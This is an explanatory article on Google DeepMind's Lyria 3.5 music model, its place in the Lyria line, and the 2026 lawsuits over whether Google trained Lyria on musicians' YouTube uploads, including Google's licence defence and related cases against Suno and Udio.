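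Ten sample prompts made up most of the section on Lyria 3.5. The shorter ones resemble lists of tags, such as a request for slow, sensual neo-soul with a deep male voice and electric piano. Others describe an arrangement in more detail, such as Afro-pop and jazz over Caribbean rhythms at 108 beats a minute in F major, with steel pans and horns that answer each sung line. Several are for music from particular places, including Brazilian funk carioca, Chilean-style reggaeton and a Hindi singer-songwriter piece. The samples show the range of styles Google wants people to try, but they are less useful for judging progress because Google chose them and did not include Lyria 3 Pro's versions of the same prompts.

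DeepMind wrote on the page that it was "still working on improving key capabilities", without naming them, and advised users to check their tracks carefully.

It listed three other members of the family: Lyria RealTime, Magenta RealTime and one called just "Lyria", which had a line about exploring genres but no version number. Lyria 3 Pro had no separate entry.

The credits listed the developers of Lyria 3 and Lyria 2 but had no separate list for Lyria 3.5. Hayk Martiros, who created Riffusion with Seth Forsgren, was among the developers of Lyria 3. Google released that model six days before it announced the takeover of his company, so he may have started working with Google before the announcement, or Google may have added his name for later work on the model.

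### Where Lyria 3.5 fits in the model line

Lyria 3.5 succeeds Lyria 3 Pro. Both make complete songs with verses and choruses. Google Cloud gives a maximum length of 184 seconds for Lyria 3 Pro, and DeepMind gives three minutes for Lyria 3.5. By September, Lyria 3.5 had taken over as the full-length model in the Gemini API's guides.

| Model | In the Gemini API since | Length | Position in autumn 2026 |
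|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria 3 Clip | 25 March 2026 | 30 seconds | Still the model for short clips |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 25 March 2026 | About 3 minutes | Replaced by Lyria 3.5 in the Gemini API's guides |
| Lyria 3.5 | 3 September 2026 | Up to 3 minutes | Current model for full songs |

Google Cloud still listed the older Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3 Clip as previews on a page it updated on 24 November. Companies that had built products on Lyria 3 Pro could apparently keep using it there.

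Google has not said whether it trained Lyria 3.5 from scratch or continued training an existing model, though the name suggests an improved Lyria 3 more than a new design. Lyria 3.5 does not appear to have its own model card. Google DeepMind last updated the Lyria 3 card in March, four months before Lyria 3.5 came out, and the card still describes Lyria 3 as Google's most capable music model.

Google had not released a newer Lyria by early December. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's announcements to developers, lists several new Gemini models in November but no new music model up to 3 December. A December copy of Google DeepMind's page gives Lyria 3.5 as the latest version.

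## March to December 2026: the dispute over what Lyria was trained on

Google has never named the music it used to train any version of Lyria, and has described its right to use that music only in general terms. When Lyria 3 came out in February 2026, Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Google had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements". In March, Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube* interpreted that sentence to mean that Google trained on music that it and YouTube were allowed to use under their "terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law". By July, Music Business Worldwide was attributing those words to Google.

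Google's wording is broader than the reports that describe the training data as licensed. Partner agreements are contracts that Google negotiates with companies such as record labels. Terms of service are standard conditions that anyone accepts when uploading a video. "Applicable law" could also cover music used without permission, because US law allows some such copying as "fair use". Google has not said how much of the data falls under each category, so its wording would fit a mostly licensed collection or one that relies mainly on fair use.

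Google has acknowledged training Gemini and its video model, Veo, on YouTube uploads, but it won't confirm whether it also trained Lyria on them, according to Shopifreaks' *Independent musicians sue Google over claims it used their YouTube uploads* (2026). That article relayed The Verge's view that Google wanted to keep plausible deniability during a lawsuit.

### The musicians' lawsuit

On 6 March, ten musicians and one band's company sued Google in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois. The plaintiffs include Sam Kogon, a singer-songwriter from New York; David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter who sings with the R&B band Attack the Sound; and Magnus Fiennes, who wrote the score for the BBC series *Death in Paradise*. All of them except Kogon had already sued Suno and Udio. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026),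 Google was the fourth AI developer the group had sued. The musicians want to represent many others in a class action, which the court would have to approve.

The musicians' law firm, Loevy & Loevy, set out their case in its *Complaint* (2026). The musicians mainly allege that Google copied their recordings, compositions and lyrics without permission or payment and used them to train Lyria 3. They also accuse Google of removing the information that identified each song's owner, bypassing technical protections against copying, and helping Lyria's users infringe copyright. They claim under Illinois privacy law that Google extracted their "voiceprints", measurements that can identify a person by voice, without written consent. Other claims include false advertising and false endorsement.

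The evidence that Google used these particular songs is circumstantial. The songs were on YouTube while Google was developing Lyria, and Google had built research datasets from YouTube before. One of them, AudioSet, contains ten-second clips from more than two million videos, over a million of them labelled "Music". Loevy & Loevy also cite a January 2024 Billboard report in which four sources said Google had trained AI on major-label recordings before it approached the labels for deals. If the sources were right, Google did not always get permission first, but that doesn't show that it used music by Woulard or Kogon. Loevy & Loevy make many of the key allegations "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use when their clients believe something but don't know it directly.

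### Where the 44 million clips and 280,000 hours come from

The complaint opens by alleging that Google copied "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". Both numbers come from Google research papers about two models older than Lyria.

| Model | Paper | What the model does | Clips | Hours | Average clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan | 2022 | Matches music with words | About 44 million | About 370,000 | 30 seconds |
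| MusicLM | 2023 | Generates music from text | 5 million | 280,000 | 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| Lyria 3 | None | Generates songs with vocals | Not published | Not published | Not published |

For MuLan, Google's researchers collected about 50 million music videos from the internet, took 30 seconds of sound from each and filtered out some of the clips. MusicLM used a separate collection of longer clips. The opening of the complaint therefore combines the number of clips in one dataset with the number of hours in the other. Later, Loevy & Loevy give the figures separately and explain that these cover only what Google published. They allege that Lyria's datasets were "substantially larger", again on information and belief.

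Neither figure describes Lyria, but Bloomberg Law summarised the suit as alleging that Lyria 3 used 44 million clips and 280,000 hours "of the artists' music". The summary is also wrong to describe the music as the artists', because the clips came from all over the internet and nobody has shown how many, if any, belonged to the people suing.

The papers are better evidence of what Google could do. During training, MuLan turned each recording into an embedding, and MusicLM learned to generate music from those embeddings. Embeddings of a user's words could replace them later, so Google could train on huge amounts of music that nobody had described. Lyria 3 seems to work differently. Loevy & Loevy describe a system that predicts audio tokens, as MusicLM did, while Google DeepMind's model card describes latent diffusion and recordings with text captions. Either method requires copies of recordings,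 so the difference does little to weaken the copyright claim, but it does weaken the suggestion that Lyria 3 simply continued the earlier work with the same kind of data.

Loevy & Loevy also compare Lyria 3 with Magenta RealTime, which Google trained on about 190,000 hours of permissively licensed stock music. Magenta RealTime makes mostly instrumentals, while Lyria 3 generates realistic vocals, and they argue that Google gained this advantage by training on copyrighted songs. But the two models also differ in design and purpose, so the training data may explain only part of the gap.

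### Google's defence

On 8 June, Google asked the judge, Sunil Harjani, to dismiss the whole case. At this stage a court generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so Google did not have to say whether it had trained Lyria on the songs. Google (2026) put a licence at the centre of its defence:

1. The musicians chose to put their songs on YouTube and accepted its terms of service.
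2. Those terms give YouTube and its affiliates a licence to use uploads anywhere in the world without paying royalties, and to pass that right on to others. The licence includes the right to copy the uploads and make new works from them.
3. The affiliates are the other companies in the Alphabet group, including Google.
4. A copyright owner cannot sue a licensee for doing what the licence allows. Even if Google trained Lyria on the songs, it therefore had permission.

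The first step is open to challenge because someone other than the musician may have uploaded the work. Fiennes, for example, owns the music in *Freefonix*, a children's series whose 40 episodes are all on YouTube. Loevy & Loevy do not say who uploaded them. If a broadcaster did, Fiennes may never have accepted YouTube's terms for that music.

Songs can also reach YouTube through a distributor, as the Chicago band Directrix's songs do. Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* explained that labels and distributors have their own contracts with YouTube, which presumably give Google narrower rights. Many independent artists use a distributor for their songs but upload their videos themselves, so different terms may apply to the same song.

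Google's other main argument was that the musicians had only an "unsupported hypothesis" that it used their work, and that they had not identified any Lyria song that resembled one of theirs. Complete Music Update objected that musicians have to guess because Google keeps its training data secret, and that Google was now using this secrecy against them. That is a reasonable objection to the first point, but the lack of a matching song is a more substantial gap, since the musicians could have used Lyria 3 to look for one. Still, it does not show that Google left their songs out, because a model can learn from a recording without reproducing it, and Google says it filters Lyria's output against existing content.

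Google also challenged the claims individually. It pointed out that Directrix and the Atlanta producer Michael Mell had not registered their copyrights before suing, as US law requires. It said the claim that it helped users infringe copyright requires proof that it induced the infringement, citing the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in a case between Cox and Sony. It argued that the musicians had identified no step in Lyria's training that extracted a voiceprint. In a footnote, Google accepted that the YouTube licence does not cover the voiceprint claim, because Illinois requires separate written consent, but argued that federal copyright law overrides that claim.

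Fair use, the usual defence of AI companies, was not one of the grounds for dismissal. The *Joint Initial Status Report* by the two sides' lead lawyers, Kimbarovsky and Schapiro (2026), listed it in May among the defences that Google expected to use. If the judge rejects the licence argument, Google can still argue that training Lyria on the songs without permission was legal.

### The musicians' reply

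The musicians answered in late June that YouTube's terms allow use "in connection with the service", according to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026). They argue that this doesn't let Google feed whole catalogues of music into a competing product. Google had quoted older versions of the terms that allow use in connection with the "business" of YouTube and its affiliates, but it left out some words just before that phrase. The two sides are probably quoting different parts of the same sentence. The musicians' part suggests hosting and streaming videos, while Google's could cover almost anything the company sells, including Lyria.

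The musicians also disputed that they had personally uploaded the songs, accepted the version of the terms that Google chose, or had the authority to grant a licence for every owner. Different people can own a recording, its composition and its lyrics, so one owner's acceptance of the terms would not necessarily bind the others.

Harjani does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December. In May, Google said it would ask him to postpone discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, until he had decided whether to dismiss the case. The musicians planned to oppose the delay. Discovery could show what is in Lyria's training data, although a confidentiality order might keep the details from the public.

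In November, shareholder Phil Rosen sued Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 other directors and executives on the company's behalf (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). Rosen alleges that they let Google train its AI, including Lyria, on copied work while describing it to investors as "responsible AI". Any damages would go to Alphabet. The suit relies on earlier cases brought by authors, artists and musicians, so it adds legal pressure but little evidence about Lyria.

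### Suno, Udio and the Munich ruling

Unlike Google, Suno and Udio do not own a video platform that gets a licence from everyone who uploads to it. The major labels sued both companies in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner later settled with both companies. As part of the Udio settlements, the labels agreed to build licensed AI music platforms. At the end of July 2026, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing Udio. Sony had also filed a second case against Udio on 20 July, over more than 30,000 recordings. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reported that the court had refused to let Sony expand the first case. Suno also faces a class action over voiceprints and likenesses by artists including Jason Isbell. Houghton's *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026) reported that by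 30 November a judge had refused to dismiss the case and The Chicks and 15 others had joined it. The Illinois musicians make a similar voiceprint claim against Google, which the Suno decision does not settle.

Suno lost a case in Germany on 31 July, two days after Google released Lyria 3.5. The Next Web reported that a Munich court found Suno's models had memorised songs and could reproduce them. Some versions of the models were on German servers, and the court ruled that Europe's copyright exception for text and data mining did not protect them. It held Suno responsible for infringing songs the models produced, even when users had written complicated prompts to get them. The court also claimed authority over training outside the EU. It analysed American fair use itself and decided that the defence did not apply. Suno can appeal.

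The API's blocks on artists' voices and copyrighted lyrics could help Google avoid part of Suno's problem, because they make infringing songs less likely. They would not remove a memorised song from the model, but the Illinois musicians have not shown that Lyria has memorised any.

### What the case could mean for Lyria 3.5

The musicians sued almost five months before Lyria 3.5 came out, so their complaint does not mention it. They include "related tools" such as Flow Music in the complaint, and they allege that Google stored the copies it made for the first Lyria and reused them for Lyria 2 and Lyria 3. If they can prove this, they will have good reason to ask whether Google used those copies for Lyria 3.5 too.

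If Google's licence argument succeeds, it would probably protect Lyria 3.5 too, because the permission would come from YouTube's terms, whatever the model version. Google could then train on music that independent artists upload directly, without asking or paying them. It might still need separate permission for music supplied under a label's or distributor's own contract.

Besides damages, the musicians have asked the court to order Google to destroy the training datasets and, where necessary, to delete or change the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Such an order could affect Lyria 3.5 if Google built it from Lyria 3's weights or trained it on the same recordings, but would be less likely to if Google trained it from scratch on other music. The case could settle before anyone outside Google learns how Lyria 3.5 was trained, but as of late May the two sides had not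 begun to negotiate.
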